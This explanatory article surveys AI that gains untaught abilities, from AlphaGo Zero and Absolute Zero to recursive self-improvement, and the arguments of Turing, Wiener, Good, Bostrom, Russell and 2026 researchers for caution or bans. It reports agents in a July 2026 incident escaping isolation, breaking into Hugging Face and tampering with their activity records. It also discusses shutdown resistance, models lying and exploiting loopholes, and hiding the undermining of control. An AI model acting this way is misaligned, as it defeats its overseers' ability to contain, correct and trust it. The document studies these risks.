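# Calls for caution about AI systems that acquire capabilities without human instruction

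## What it means for a machine to learn something nobody taught it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers build systems that improve from data or practice, instead of writing out each step of their behaviour. Any such system ends up with abilities that its makers did not spell out. Some game programs have even reached superhuman skill without any human games to copy. Large language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece, show habits that no one set as a goal, and AI now does part of the work of building its successors. Many researchers, developers and campaigners argue for deliberate restraint with such systems. Their proposals range from extra checks to a ban on AI that improves itself without human approval. Others deny that such abilities need special care.

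*Training* adjusts a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs score better on some measure. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training used in most of the examples below, that measure is a *reward*, a number that a program assigns to an outcome, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training makes the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely.

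### Four senses of "without human instruction"

An ability may be *not programmed*, meaning that the system extracts the rule from data and nobody writes it. No engineer wrote down Go strategy for the first version of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from the London company DeepMind. Human players still supplied examples of strategy, because the program started from thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals, as Silver and Hassabis of DeepMind recount in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017).

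An ability may also be *not demonstrated*, meaning that the system never sees a skilled performance of it. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned through *self-play*, training in which a system generates its own practice by competing with copies of itself or setting tasks for them.

Other abilities are *not intended*. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on small programming puzzles, rewarding correct answers in the right format. The models began to write step-by-step plans as comments between lines of code, though the reward did not require comments. The base models had presumably already seen plenty of commented code, so the training may have brought out the habit rather than created it. The related term *emergent ability* refers to an ability that is absent in smaller models and appears in larger ones, seemingly without warning.

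Finally, an improvement can be *self-produced*, when AI improves the process that makes AI. Google's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write candidate programs, and an automatic test scores each one. It found faster routines for multiplying matrices, the basic arithmetic of neural networks, along with better data-centre schedules and simpler chip circuits. Google added these to the infrastructure on which it develops AI. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call this the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development.

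A capability can easily be untaught in one of these senses but not another. Strictly, an *untaught capability* is one that no person programmed, demonstrated or set as a training goal. AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go doesn't meet this definition, because DeepMind trained it to win at Go. The planning comments meet it but are much less impressive. An argument about unintended abilities that relies on how impressive the Go result is needs an extra step.

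### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with six steps.

1. The engineers start with a neural network whose parameters are random. It takes in a board position and gives out a probability for every possible move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v).
2. Before each move the program runs a tree search, which Quanta Magazine (2017) explains as a branching diagram of moves, replies, and replies to those replies. The search cannot follow every branch to the end of the game, so the network's estimate v stands in for the part it leaves out. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these trials per move, in about 0.4 seconds.
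3. The search counts how often it went down each branch and turns the counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. The program picks its move from π.
4. When the game is over, the rules of Go settle the winner, z, as +1 or −1.
5. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π, and v closer to z.
6. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

Step 5 minimises (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖². The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters θ small so that the network does not merely memorise its games. The network improves because of step 3. Lookahead lets a weak network play better than it could on its own, so the network can always learn by imitating a slightly stronger player, which is itself combined with search.

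The first run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match. A second run, with a larger network, took about 40 days and 29 million games. That program won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

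Silver and colleagues also compared self-play with human teaching by training a second network of the same design to predict expert moves from a database of human games. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught network beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. Through self-play, the network found corner sequences that professionals already knew, and later found variations that were new to them. It learned "ladders", a capturing pattern that beginners meet in their first lessons, late by human standards.

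All this happened without human intervention only in the narrow sense that nobody stepped in during a run. DeepMind's engineers had supplied the rules, the score, the search method and the design of the network. Silver and Hassabis describe the technique as no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge, which is a fair description of the moves but misleading about the set-up.

### From Go to language models

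Go differs from most human problems because its rules alone determine who won. To use self-play with language models, researchers needed a substitute for those rules. Zhao and colleagues used the programming language Python because a computer can run a program and check the output.

The Absolute Zero Reasoner uses one language model in two roles. As proposer, the model receives a few of its earlier puzzles and a request for something different, and writes a short program with an input. Python runs the program, checks that it gives the same output twice, and records the result. As solver, the model must supply a missing piece: the output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself from a set of examples. Python checks the answer. The researchers seeded the process with a single program that returns its input.

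The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − r̄, where r̄ is the share of the solver's attempts at a puzzle that succeed, but it earns nothing if the solver always fails or always succeeds. A puzzle solved once in four tries earns the proposer 0.75, and one solved three times in four earns it 0.25. This pushes the proposer towards puzzles that the solver can only just solve, and these get harder as the solver improves.

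A 7-billion-parameter coding model that saw no human-written puzzles in this phase raised its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best rival in the comparison, trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, scored 48.6. That lead is small, and the version built on a general-purpose model reached only 46.8. The gains in mathematics are more striking, because both versions practised only on code. Mathematics scores rose by 10.9 points for the general-purpose model and 15.2 for the coding one, against an average of 0.65 for models that other teams had trained on expert-chosen coding problems.

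Most of the gain came from practice with a reliable checker, and less of it came from the machine learning to set its own tasks than the description suggests. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer and let it keep writing puzzles from a prompt, the general-purpose model's average fell by only 1.4 points.

The paper reports an "uh-oh moment": a version built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model occasionally produced disturbing text while working through a puzzle, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The paper lists as a limitation that it does not address how to manage a self-improving system safely, and it concludes that such training still needs human oversight. The passage is relevant to *alignment*, the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, but it is weak evidence of a mismatch.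 The model could only write and answer Python puzzles in training, and a sentence in its working is not a goal it was acting on. The passage does show that rewarding correct answers places no limit on what else a model writes while reaching them.

### What people still supply

| System | Rules or test | Reward | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AlphaGo | Rules of Go | Match with expert moves, then wins | Thousands of human games |
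| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of Go | Wins and losses | None |
| Absolute Zero | Python, three puzzle types, a list of banned software packages | Fixed formulas for proposer and solver | The text and code behind the base model, plus one seed program |
| AlphaEvolve | A problem with an automatic test | The test score | The text and code behind its language models |

In every case, people also supplied the computing power and decided to start the training. The "zero" in Absolute Zero applies only to the last phase of training. Before that phase, the model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing and was already scoring 40.

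The reward column matters most for the later argument. Chen and colleagues treat every self-improvement loop as a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgment, and they rank the signals. Formal proof checkers come first because they never accept a false result. Next come tests that run a program, which are reliable but incomplete, then AI models that act as judges, and last a model's own confidence in its answer. In the papers they surveyed, the strength of self-improvement roughly follows this order, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. In one experiment they cite, models from three companies criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information in each round fell by 55 per cent, and a single verification step in the third round restarted progress. Go and Python puzzles have signals near the top of the ranking,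 but no one has found a checker for deciding which research question deserves a year's work.

### When improvement becomes recursive

In *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), AI improves the AI or the research process that makes the next improvement. In *full RSI*, an AI system designs and builds its successor with no human involvement. *Automated AI R&D* is a broader term for AI systems doing the engineering and research that produce new AI systems, with or without human direction. The worry that such a process could accelerate out of control dates back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the result an "intelligence explosion".

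In 2015, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement (RSI). In self-modification, a program changes its own code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. In self-improvement, the program gets better but its basic method stays the same. In RSI, the program can repeatedly replace the method itself, and each version is better than the last at producing the next.

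By this standard, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is a case of self-improvement. Forty days of training made it a stronger Go player but did not change its learning algorithm. Absolute Zero goes slightly further because training also changes how the model sets its tasks, but the reward formulas and the training procedure stay as the researchers wrote them.

Chen and colleagues draw a different distinction, between bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside test, and open-ended RSI, where it also changes the test. Whether AlphaEvolve counts as RSI depends on the definition. It belongs to RSI in the broad sense because its output speeds up the development of later AI, but it falls outside the survey's stricter category because it works against tests that it did not choose and does not alter. People who say RSI has begun and people who say it is far off may therefore be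 describing the same system under different definitions.

### From human-run research to a closed loop

The survey also sorts systems by who approves each improvement. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews every change, as when a programmer accepts or rejects an AI's suggestions. With a *human on the loop*, the system uses an automatic signal to pick the better changes, while people audit the outcomes and control what goes into use. In a *closed loop*, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review.

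A second scale, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides AI development into five stages. In the first, before 2023, people wrote all the code, and in the second, chatbots helped them. The third brought coding agents, which pursue a task through many steps on their own. In the fourth, the present stage, agents delegate work to other agents, and in the fifth, agents design and train their successor models. Chen and colleagues place most published work in the third and fourth stages, and nearly all of it with a human on the loop.

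The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the versions, each tested on coding benchmarks that people chose. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the tests evolve together with the agents, which brings it closer to open-ended recursive self-improvement. The closest published system to a closed loop is A-Evolve-Training, which ran all of the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds and several weeks without human involvement. It proposed changes to data and method, launched the runs, read the results and chose what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. Partway through, its internal measure of progress reached record highs while the external score did not change, and the system began to count high internal scores against a candidate.

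That last detail is the most interesting, since a loop that can detect a misleading measure needs less human supervision than one that cannot. Still, people had set the objective and the permitted changes, and the model was much smaller than a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. None of the systems in the survey amounts to full RSI. According to Anthropic, AI already does much of the execution at the frontier developers, while people still choose the research directions.

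The survey is a preprint covering a sample of papers, which a single annotator classified. Nearly three-quarters of the papers date from 2026, too recent for much independent checking. The survey also covers the most advanced practice only through what companies publish, so a developer could be further along the scale than the literature shows.

The far end of the scale matters because of *loss of control*, a state in which people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat control as a capacity spread over developers, governments and technical safeguards, and compare how fast it grows with how fast AI capability grows. If capability grows faster, the gap widens, though they stress that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin and that neither quantity has an agreed measure. The scale of loop closure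 has a similar weakness, since Chen and colleagues found no way for a developer to show outsiders that its training loop stays below a given threshold of self-improvement.

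## The argument that learning machines outrun their makers' understanding

The oldest reason for not worrying about untaught capabilities is the belief that machines cannot have them. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace published an account of the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of every computer, each of a machine's abilities comes from a person who understood it, and its makers always know what it can do.

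### Turing's answer to Lovelace

Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician who helped found computer science, argued that writing a machine's rules is different from knowing what follows from them. He had set up a small program on a computer in Manchester that took a sixteen-digit number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict what it would return for a new number. He thought people believe that machines never surprise them because they assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact.

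That reply is only a partial answer. Somebody wrote every line of the Manchester program, and anyone with the code and enough patience could work out its next output. Reading the code helps much less with a machine that learns. Turing proposed that engineers write a simple "child machine" and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments, which is reinforcement learning in outline. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

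Turing expected some readers to find a learning machine paradoxical, since a machine's rules are supposed to determine everything it does and so cannot change. He answered that the rules of learning stay fixed while lesser, temporary rules change, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. AlphaGo Zero fits this description, since its parameters changed while its learning algorithm did not. Lovelace's remark is true of the algorithm but not of the play it produced.

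Turing wanted a quicker way to produce an adult mind than writing it by hand, which he reckoned might take sixty programmers fifty years of steady work. His method left the teacher largely ignorant of what went on inside the machine, but he did not present this as a warning. The same paper compares minds to atomic piles, an image that later writers on danger would recognise. In a pile below a critical size, the disturbance from one incoming neutron dies away, while above that size it grows until the pile destroys itself. Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical, because an idea put into them produces less than one idea in return. He asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine, and left the question open.

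### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Ten years later, Norbert Wiener treated the teacher's ignorance as a reason for caution. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture published in the journal *Science* in May 1960, Wiener (1960) attacked the common view that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He thought this view falsely reassured people that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

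Wiener's main example was IBM's checkers (draughts) program. A simple game program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to study past games, works out which weights would have best separated the wins from the losses, and adopts them. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat its programmer, although it was still clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy at every stage.

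Wiener granted that people may be able to understand any machine eventually, but he worried that they might do so only long after it had finished its task, when criticism no longer helps. Control requires timely information as well as the power to act. He pointed out that a patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because the body sends back no signal about its position. People who can switch a machine off but cannot tell when they should are in much the same condition. For example, the owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

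Wiener also warned about the purposes people give machines. He retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

He applied the point to nuclear war. A machine could not learn to fight one from experience, because enough real wars to learn from would probably kill everyone. It would have to practise on war games, and if the scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. The example is still a good one because it combines a score that stands in for a purpose, a test that can never match the real conditions, and a mistake after which there is no second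 attempt.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a reply in September and called it a refutation in the title. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. "A machine is not a genie", Samuel wrote, and it "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from these by rules the programmer laid down. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

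Samuel held to this view for the rest of his career. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later preoccupation with automation almost paranoid and his fears largely unjustified, since the computer had done so much for human progress.

Wiener's argument requires a machine that is faster than its supervisors, a purpose that they have stated imperfectly, and no chance to interrupt. It does not require the machine to have a will. Samuel was right that the checkers program had no will of its own and that every step it took followed from rules a person had written, but his own formula allows for all three of Wiener's conditions. A machine's subsidiary intentions may derive from its programmer's, but that is little comfort if he failed to foresee them.

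Wiener drew more from the checkers program than it could support. He said that such machines escape from the completely effective control of the people who made them. A program that beats its author at checkers plays better than he does, but he can still switch it off, and he has lost only a game. Wiener also wrote about genies, clever slaves and the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would take over, so he partly invited a reply about whether machines have wills.

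Samuel's 1981 verdict is a fair judgment on twenty years of computing. It is less informative about machines that learn a great deal and act where nobody can interrupt them, because hardly any existed. Samuel also shared Wiener's 1952 optimism about automation despite rejecting one of the main reasons for it. He attributed that optimism partly to a belief that computers would always remain at a much lower level of organisation than the brain, and observed that advances in computing had since undermined this belief.

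### Good's argument, premise by premise

Wiener worried about machines that act too fast, while Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered machines that design other machines. Good's 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, contains a short argument that almost every later writer on recursive self-improvement repeats.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
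2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

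The first ultraintelligent machine could probably design a better machine, because it would be the best that people could build and it would be a better designer than they are. An intelligence explosion requires two more assumptions, which do not follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Each improvement must make the next one easy enough that the gains do not dwindle, and the improvements must follow one another quickly. Thorstad disputes this part of the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that its assumptions about growth lack support.

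Later versions of the argument are more careful. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, start from human-level AI instead of ultraintelligence and replace Good's "unquestionably" with "a good chance". They also expand his proviso into two possible outcomes, arguing that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

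Good was arguing for speed rather than caution. His article opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and the proviso about docility is only a brief qualification. The proviso matters a great deal, though, because people would have to judge whether the machine's advice about controlling it was true, and the machine would by definition be better at judging than they are. A machine that was not docile could give advice that only looked helpful, so people would need good evidence of its docility before relying on its answer. They would need such evidence again for each successor.

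Good's passage still shapes the discussion. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quotes it alongside a forecast that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

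### Bostrom and Russell on goals

Good did not explain why a machine might fail to be docile, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general answer in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a more capable machine need not have better aims. Developing earlier work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, he also argued that capable agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Whatever an agent is trying to achieve, it will usually achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its present goal, and gathers resources. A machine that aims only to make paperclips has a reason to resist shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people, because it can't make paperclips when it is switched off.

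Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started from Wiener's point about purposes. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he compares the usual way of building AI, giving a machine a fixed objective to pursue, to King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop people from correcting it. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so if someone switches it off. Russell proposes building machines that stay uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to accept correction.

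Learning adds another way for the result to differ from the wish. Wiener's literal-minded genie at least pursues the wish as stated, whereas a learned system may pursue something that nobody stated. If engineers train a robot to bring them a cup in rooms where the cup is the only red object, the robot may learn to bring cups, or it may learn to bring red things. Both habits earn a perfect score in training, and they lead to different behavior only in a room with another red object, such as a vase. Checking the reward would not reveal that the robot had learned the wrong habit, because the reward itself was correct.

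Bostrom's intermediate aims resemble what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, since they follow from a goal that people supplied. Bostrom's argument could therefore still hold even if Samuel is right that a machine has no will.

Both Bostrom and Russell describe an agent that pursues a goal consistently and can take its own shutdown into account. AlphaGo Zero played to win, but it received only board positions, so it had no way to represent an off switch. Agents built from language models come closer to the description, because they plan over many steps and use computers. Even so, "most goals" refers to the goals an agent could conceivably have, and training does not draw from these at random, since developers discard systems that behave badly. Bostrom's argument shows that an agent can be dangerous without malice, but it leaves open how often training will produce a dangerous agent.

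### The case for caution in five premises

Put together, these arguments yield a general case for restraint.

1. *The makers do not know exactly what the system has learned.* They wrote the training procedure, while the abilities, and any aims, are in parameters that nobody wrote.
2. *Tests cover only what the testers think to test.* An ability or habit that nobody imagined has no test.
3. *Change may outpace review.* The system may act, or turn into a different system, before anyone has finished checking it.
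4. *Some errors are permanent.*
5. *Where an error could be both hidden and permanent, the people who want to proceed should have to show that it is safe to do so.*

It follows that the burden of proof falls on proceeding, and that critics do not have to prove danger before asking for delay.

The premise about the makers' ignorance applies to any learned system, even an email filter, and supports very little by itself. Employers do not know exactly what their employees know or think either, and Turing accepted that a teacher can partly predict a pupil's behavior. Ignorance matters because it makes developers rely heavily on observing how the system behaves. Such testing has limits for every learned system, but the limits are greater for some than for others. Playing games tests a Go program thoroughly because it has only one task, whereas no set of tests can be complete for a general language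 model because there is no complete list of its tasks.

The premise about pace combines a claim about how fast a machine operates with a claim about how fast it changes. Wiener was mostly concerned with speed of operation, which is a problem with any fast machine, whether or not it learns. Speed of change is a problem mainly for self-improvement, because once AI does the research, the next version may be ready before reviewers have finished examining the last one. After an ordinary training run, the model stays as it is, and the developer can take a month or a year to examine it, though competition may make the developer unwilling to wait.

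*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a position paper, gives three reasons for thinking that automated research is riskier than research by people, and it tries to estimate how much output people would have to supervise. Outside reviewers may have even more trouble keeping up. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026), 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, out of public view.

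Whether an error is permanent depends more on what a system can access than on how it learned. A Go program can do no lasting harm, but an agent with access to outside computers might, even if nobody retrains it. Self-improvement can also make an error permanent if one generation passes a flaw to the next and later checks, which earlier generations helped build, fail to find it.

The rule about the burden of proof is the most disputed of the five premises, because it is a judgment about how to act, which no experiment can establish. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to patients who die before a treatment arrives, so a rule that counts only the errors of proceeding is one-sided. Wiener made the weaker claim that using new powers faster is not always better, which removes a presumption in favour of speed without creating one against it. The rule also leaves open how much proof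 is enough, so two people could accept all five premises and still disagree about whether to ask for another round of testing or a ban.

### The restatement of September 2026

For most of its history, this argument was about machines that did not exist. On 3 October 2026, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to believe it might happen soon (reported by 董 in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn). Hinton was commenting on *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper he had just published with 21 others.

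GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by an AI governance research organisation, dates the paper to 28 September. The other signatories include fellow neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. The last three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper does not commit their companies to anything.

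Good argued from a definition, whereas Chan and colleagues cite measurements that Anthropic reports about its own work. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026, according to these reports. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The proposed mechanism does not require an ultraintelligent machine at the start. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

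In the paper's supplement, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, where a token is the piece of text a language model produces at each step. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the paper allows for a factor of ten either way. If 5,000 people had to review that output, each would face 4,000 researcher-days of work every day. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and it counts all of the company's capacity, much of which now serves customers. Even if the output were a hundredth of that size, people could not check it line by line.

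The paper adds a point about oversight that Wiener and Good did not make. If people stop doing the research, they lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice when something is wrong with it. Using AI to do the checking does not yet solve this, because nobody knows how to use AI reliably for oversight. Meanwhile, a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors.

The authors cite a July 2026 incident as evidence that containment can fail. OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests, isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. The incident shows that agents can pursue a task by means their developer did not intend and had tried to block. However,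 the agents were not building successors, so it is not evidence of an intelligence explosion, and the loss of control was not permanent.

Much of the paper consists of qualifications. It says that the gains from automated research have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. It lists diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as training runs that last three months or more as possible obstacles. It calls the evidence on computing power mixed and says that direct evidence on slow processes is lacking. The central estimates of the returns to research (r) are all above 1, the value at which progress would feed on itself, but in two of the three research fields the 90 per cent interval reaches well below 1. The underlying data also come from years when computing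 power was growing fast, which could make r look higher than it is.

The authors also hedge about the consequences. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so generally, which would give society more time. Physical experiments and supply chains might slow technology even if AI advanced quickly. Automated research could also speed up work on safety. The authors are bolder in the abstract, where they state flatly that AI is "on track to automate most AI R&D work within a few years". They base this partly on extrapolations, which they call tentative, suggesting that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

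The paper accepts most of the factual premises of the case for caution but does not endorse its conclusion about the burden of proof. It asks governments to find out how far automation has gone, to develop ways of steering and constraining an explosion, and to prepare society for the effects. The drawbacks it lists include delayed progress and the danger that a government might use such powers to slow every company except a favourite. It argues that the work is urgent because once an explosion has begun, it may be too late to develop ways to limit it. That is a good reason to prepare even if an explosion is unlikely. Stopping the research now would need a further argument, either that an explosion is probable or that no preparation could make it safe.

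## The case for forbidding AI to improve itself without human approval

Some people think that no preparation now available could make an intelligence explosion safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, hold the strongest version of this view. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that humanity will die out if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) using "anything remotely like current techniques" and with today's understanding of AI. Others who want a ban are less certain of the outcome, but they agree that developers should not build some systems until someone can show that they are safe.

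### Why a failed first attempt might be the last

Engineers mostly learn to make things safe by watching them fail. When an aircraft crashes, investigators work out why, and the next design is better. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will not work for superintelligence, because a system able to overpower humanity would not let people switch it off and try again.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, starts from the fact that nobody can adjust a model's parameters by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers already fail at problems that should be easier. Users still find wordings that get models to produce forbidden material, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. The researchers expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could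 not recover from a failure. If AI takes over AI research, systems might reach that level within months or a few years.

There is plenty of evidence that developers control today's models imperfectly, but the claim that the hard problems come late is much more difficult to check. One reason to believe it is that a system too weak to escape control has nothing to gain by trying, so its good behaviour is poor evidence about a stronger one. But failures may grow gradually. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did limited damage, and people could study what went wrong. Anyone who expects a single decisive attempt has to explain why developers would not learn enough from such incidents. One possible answer is that automated research would leave too little time between the small failures and the large one.

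Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, since governments already impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Most respondents therefore put the chance lower. Nuclear regulators can also draw on records of how often pumps and valves fail, but no such records exist for superintelligence. Still, the comparison holds even if the chance is well below 10 per cent, because a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths. But the same arithmetic would justify banning almost anything to which someone could attach a small chance of extinction.

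### The objection to full autonomy

Two physicists at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, worry particularly about autonomy. In *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a Democracy Now! interview given after the Hugging Face break-in, FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark described AI systems that "have goals on their own" and can pursue them, and he called OpenAI's rogue agent a "canary in the coal mine". FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, calls the move towards fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

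Aguirre's reason in that interview is that AI works much faster than people. His longer argument, in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), depends less on speed. He doubts that people can control a system they can neither understand nor predict, and he thinks many of the dangers would remain even if alignment were solved. A few companies with obedient superhuman AI could absorb much of the economy, and rival powers might try to stop one country from gaining a decisive military advantage. Aguirre would therefore still have reasons for a ban if MIRI's main reason disappeared.

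### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026 several people who had worked on these systems gave public warnings. Jacob Coxon, a mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In posts quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, and he suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

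According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon spent only four months at Anthropic and left before any of his shares vested, so he had no shares that could gain from talking up the company's technology. He did not claim to have witnessed wrongdoing at Anthropic, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. His accusation is about where the race between AI companies will lead.

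Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what the staff believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He agreed that current models are not an extinction threat, but said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

In the same week, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He thinks AI could fully automate AI research in anything from several months to several years. Six months of full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Developers use reinforcement learning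 to train agents to get as much reward as they can. This could teach the agents to undermine human control and hide that they are doing so. An intelligence explosion would make alignment harder and its failures more harmful.

By November, Christiano was more worried. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). His reasons included hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

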